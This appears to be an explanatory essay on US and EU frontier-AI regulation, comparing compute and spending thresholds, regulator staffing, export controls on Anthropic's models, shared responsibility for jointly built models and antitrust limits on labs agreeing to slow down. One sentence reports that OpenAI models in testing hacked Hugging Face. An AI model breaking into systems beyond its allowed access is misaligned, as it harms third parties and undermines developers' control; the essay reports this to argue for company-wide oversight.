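The draft federal Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reported that the draft included a revenue threshold. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's frontier-safety part as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports,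 according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

By December, Congress had three major proposals, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

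Revenue thresholds protect small firms, but they also exempt well-funded labs that sell nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. Under SB 53, a lab like this could train a very large model and still avoid the main duties.

### Counting models or counting firms

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because computation keeps getting cheaper. GPT-4.5's final training run cost about $340 million and used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same price per operation, a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $9 million, which hundreds of companies could afford.

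Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would be trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. They estimated the world's future computing power for AI, then divided the share used for training among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence. In their forecast, the number of new models above each threshold grows faster each year.

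They also tried thresholds that move with the largest model. About 15 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, and about seven within a factor of three. Those numbers stay roughly level, although the margins of error are wide, so a regulator could plan its staffing around them. But a moving threshold eventually exempts new models that are as dangerous as ones it used to cover. Under the factor-of-ten threshold, a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be covered if the largest run used 10²⁷, but an identical new model would not be covered once the largest run reached 10²⁸.

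The forecast counts models, and one firm may train several. If five firms trained the 15 models, a regulator would deal with five safety teams and could reuse much of its work from one model to the next.

The forecast also assumes that developers will keep dividing computation as they did before 2024, but GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that compute rules depend on a predictable link between the size of the initial training run and a model's ability. Progress in initial training has since sped up, but METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in November 2026 that OpenAI's gains since early 2026 were far faster than standard scaling laws predict. A threshold based on computation alone will therefore miss some of the improvement.

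Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should instead cover large developers as organisations, whichever models they train. One trigger they suggest is annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. OpenAI spent far more than that in 2025, while Z.ai and MiniMax spent far less than that on research computing.

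The strongest reason for a rule that covers the whole company is that some dangers arise before a company releases anything. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think a research exemption in the EU law covers such testing. A rule for the whole company could cover its security, its internal use of AI and its test environments.

A spending trigger would let a regulator watch the few firms that first reach a dangerous capability, but it would do little about the larger group that reaches the same capability more cheaply half a year later. DeepSeek's V3, for example, far outperformed GPT-4 but used only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so it fell below the EU's threshold as well. Unless the law defined AI research narrowly, a spending trigger could also cover the wrong firms, such as the autonomous-vehicle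 developer Cruise, which spent $3.6 billion in 2023.

### Why a few firms are easier to supervise

A regulator has a limited number of people to supervise developers. A team of 50 evaluators could put ten people in each of five developers, but only about one in each of the 47 that the OECD counts. With five developers, the evaluators could stay long enough to learn how each one works.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to proposals for testing models before release. The strength of such a requirement is limited by the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. With roughly five frontier labs, the government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

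In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom says he prefers a competitive market of private verifiers who are accountable for the results. Such a market may suit a large industry better than a small one. If there were only five labs to audit, a verifier that gave one of them a failing result would risk losing a fifth of its possible customers.

Oversight also costs large developers less relative to their size. If safety cases and audits cost each lab $20 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue but 14% of what MiniMax spent on research computing. Requirements strict enough to control the leading developers could therefore push out smaller ones, unless a threshold exempts them.

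### Why a few firms are harder to restrain

Large firms have more to gain from influencing the rules. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups organise more easily. If defeating a rule saves an industry $100 million, each of five equal firms gains $20 million and might spend several million on lobbying. Each of 50 firms gains only $2 million and may leave the lobbying to the others.

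Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported in June 2026 that congressional staff drafting AI legislation had taken an industry-funded trip to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted to override state laws. In the same week, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz accused political groups funded by the AI industry of trying to intimidate politicians. But AI developers do not always want the same policies. That month Anthropic published a framework that would require outside testing and give the government legal power to block models that pose catastrophic risks.

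Regulators also depend on developers for information. The DMV had to learn from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, and there may be no other agency to ask about an unreleased AI model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that lawsuits could make this problem worse, because society relies on developers to discover what their systems might do, and fear of liability can discourage them from looking. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government agencies or neutral experts to investigate risks before harm occurs.

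The Institute for Security and Technology has more confidence in liability for severe harm, which it thinks would strengthen the other duties, although it says lawmakers still have to turn the principle into a workable standard. The SAFE AI Act includes both liability and evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators might partly answer Ramakrishnan's objection, because a lab that chose not to look for a risk could not be sure that they would miss it.

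Voluntary arrangements leave gaps that matter more when there are few firms. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* noted in summer 2026 that Meta had not voluntarily submitted its models for evaluation. With about five frontier developers, Meta's absence leaves out about a fifth of them.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls, which limit the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls after a three-week shutdown but kept the power to withdraw the models again, according to SmarterX.

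The government could stop one of the three or so leading labs from supplying its best models without waiting for Congress to pass a licensing law. It would have had much more trouble stopping dozens of developers, particularly if some had published their models for anyone to download. The three-week halt also did Anthropic little visible harm, since its revenue grew 47% the following quarter.

A longer ban would be harder to sustain. At that quarter's rate, losing all its sales for three weeks would cost Anthropic about $4 billion, and it would still have to pay for its long-term computing contracts. Customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, but those companies might not have enough computing power to serve them all. If customers depended on only two developers, a government might hesitate to stop either, much as the DMV might hesitate to suspend Waymo.

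The restriction also lacked most of the procedure that the DMV follows. California's rules set out the stages of a permit and how a company can get a restriction lifted, although the term "unreasonable risk" is vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A lab that doesn't know the criteria has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials. When there are only a few labs, each can negotiate with the government directly, and the public may never learn what either side conceded.

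Anthropic was also restricting access to Fable, with safeguards to prevent customers from using it for frontier AI development. It hid the safeguards at first, then disclosed them after an outcry but kept them in place. Transformer argued that whoever decides who gets access to frontier models holds a new form of power, whatever their motives. When there are only a few such models, both the developer and the government can influence which rivals are able to keep competing by controlling access.

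### Who answers for a model built in partnership

California makes one company responsible for each self-driving vehicle, even when several firms supply parts of the service. Nuro is listed by the DMV as the holder of the driverless testing permit for cars built by Lucid. Uber, which plans to find the passengers, is not on the list. If a car breaks the permit's terms, the DMV can restrict Nuro without working out which partner was at fault.

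Responsibility is harder to assign in AI partnerships because a model can pass through several developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the company responsible for a model is generally the one that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For a consortium, it is usually the coordinator. A company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

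Suppose Google trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another company uses 10²⁵ more to adapt it. The second company has done enough training to meet the EU's threshold, but its share is well below one third of the original, so Google remains responsible for the model. If the company uses 4 × 10²⁵ instead, it takes on duties for its own version. Apple's new models, built with Google, could fall above or below the one-third mark, depending on who did the training and how much Apple added.

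Developers may also divide training among firms to stay below a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the computation used to create training data and to train any "teacher" model whose answers the new model learned from. Otherwise a firm could train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one and report only the second run. The paper would exclude openly available resources from the count, so a start-up that improved a free model would count only its own computation.

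Under SB 53, a developer's revenue includes that of any company that controls it or that it controls, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards its AI lab's total. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, which is probably too little to make the two affiliates, but OpenAI exceeds the revenue threshold by itself. A small lab that a cloud company funds but does not control could train a frontier model with that company's money and still count as small.

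### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. They weigh the benefits and harms of other arrangements, such as shared technical standards. Courts might allow an agreement to run the same safety test before each release, but one to halve the pace of development looks much more like a limit on output.

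Under antitrust law, a safety motive may not protect labs that agree to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price for projects, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that a defence cannot rest on the claim that competition is itself harmful. Labs that justified a slowdown by the dangers of racing would be making a similar claim.

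Antitrust authorities have also acted against carmakers for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers over an alleged agreement not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown would differ because, unlike pollution controls, the technology held back might endanger the public. But customers want more capable models, and a court might decide that depriving them of those models is a harm whatever the reason.

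Each lab may still legally slow down on its own, as OpenAI did in August 2026, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. Publicly promising to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, since a court could treat the promise as an invitation to collude. The subscribers who sued four labs allege an agreement, and they could recover three times their losses if they win.

American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule restricting all of them, because it treats this as political petitioning. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the participants a legal defence against competition claims. Such approval would not protect them from the European Commission, which would apply its own law to any effect on European customers.

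A slowdown is easier to negotiate among fewer labs but harder to defend in court. An agreement among four companies with most of the market can hold back progress for every customer, whereas an agreement between two of ten similar labs would leave customers with eight others. A government order would avoid that legal problem because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.
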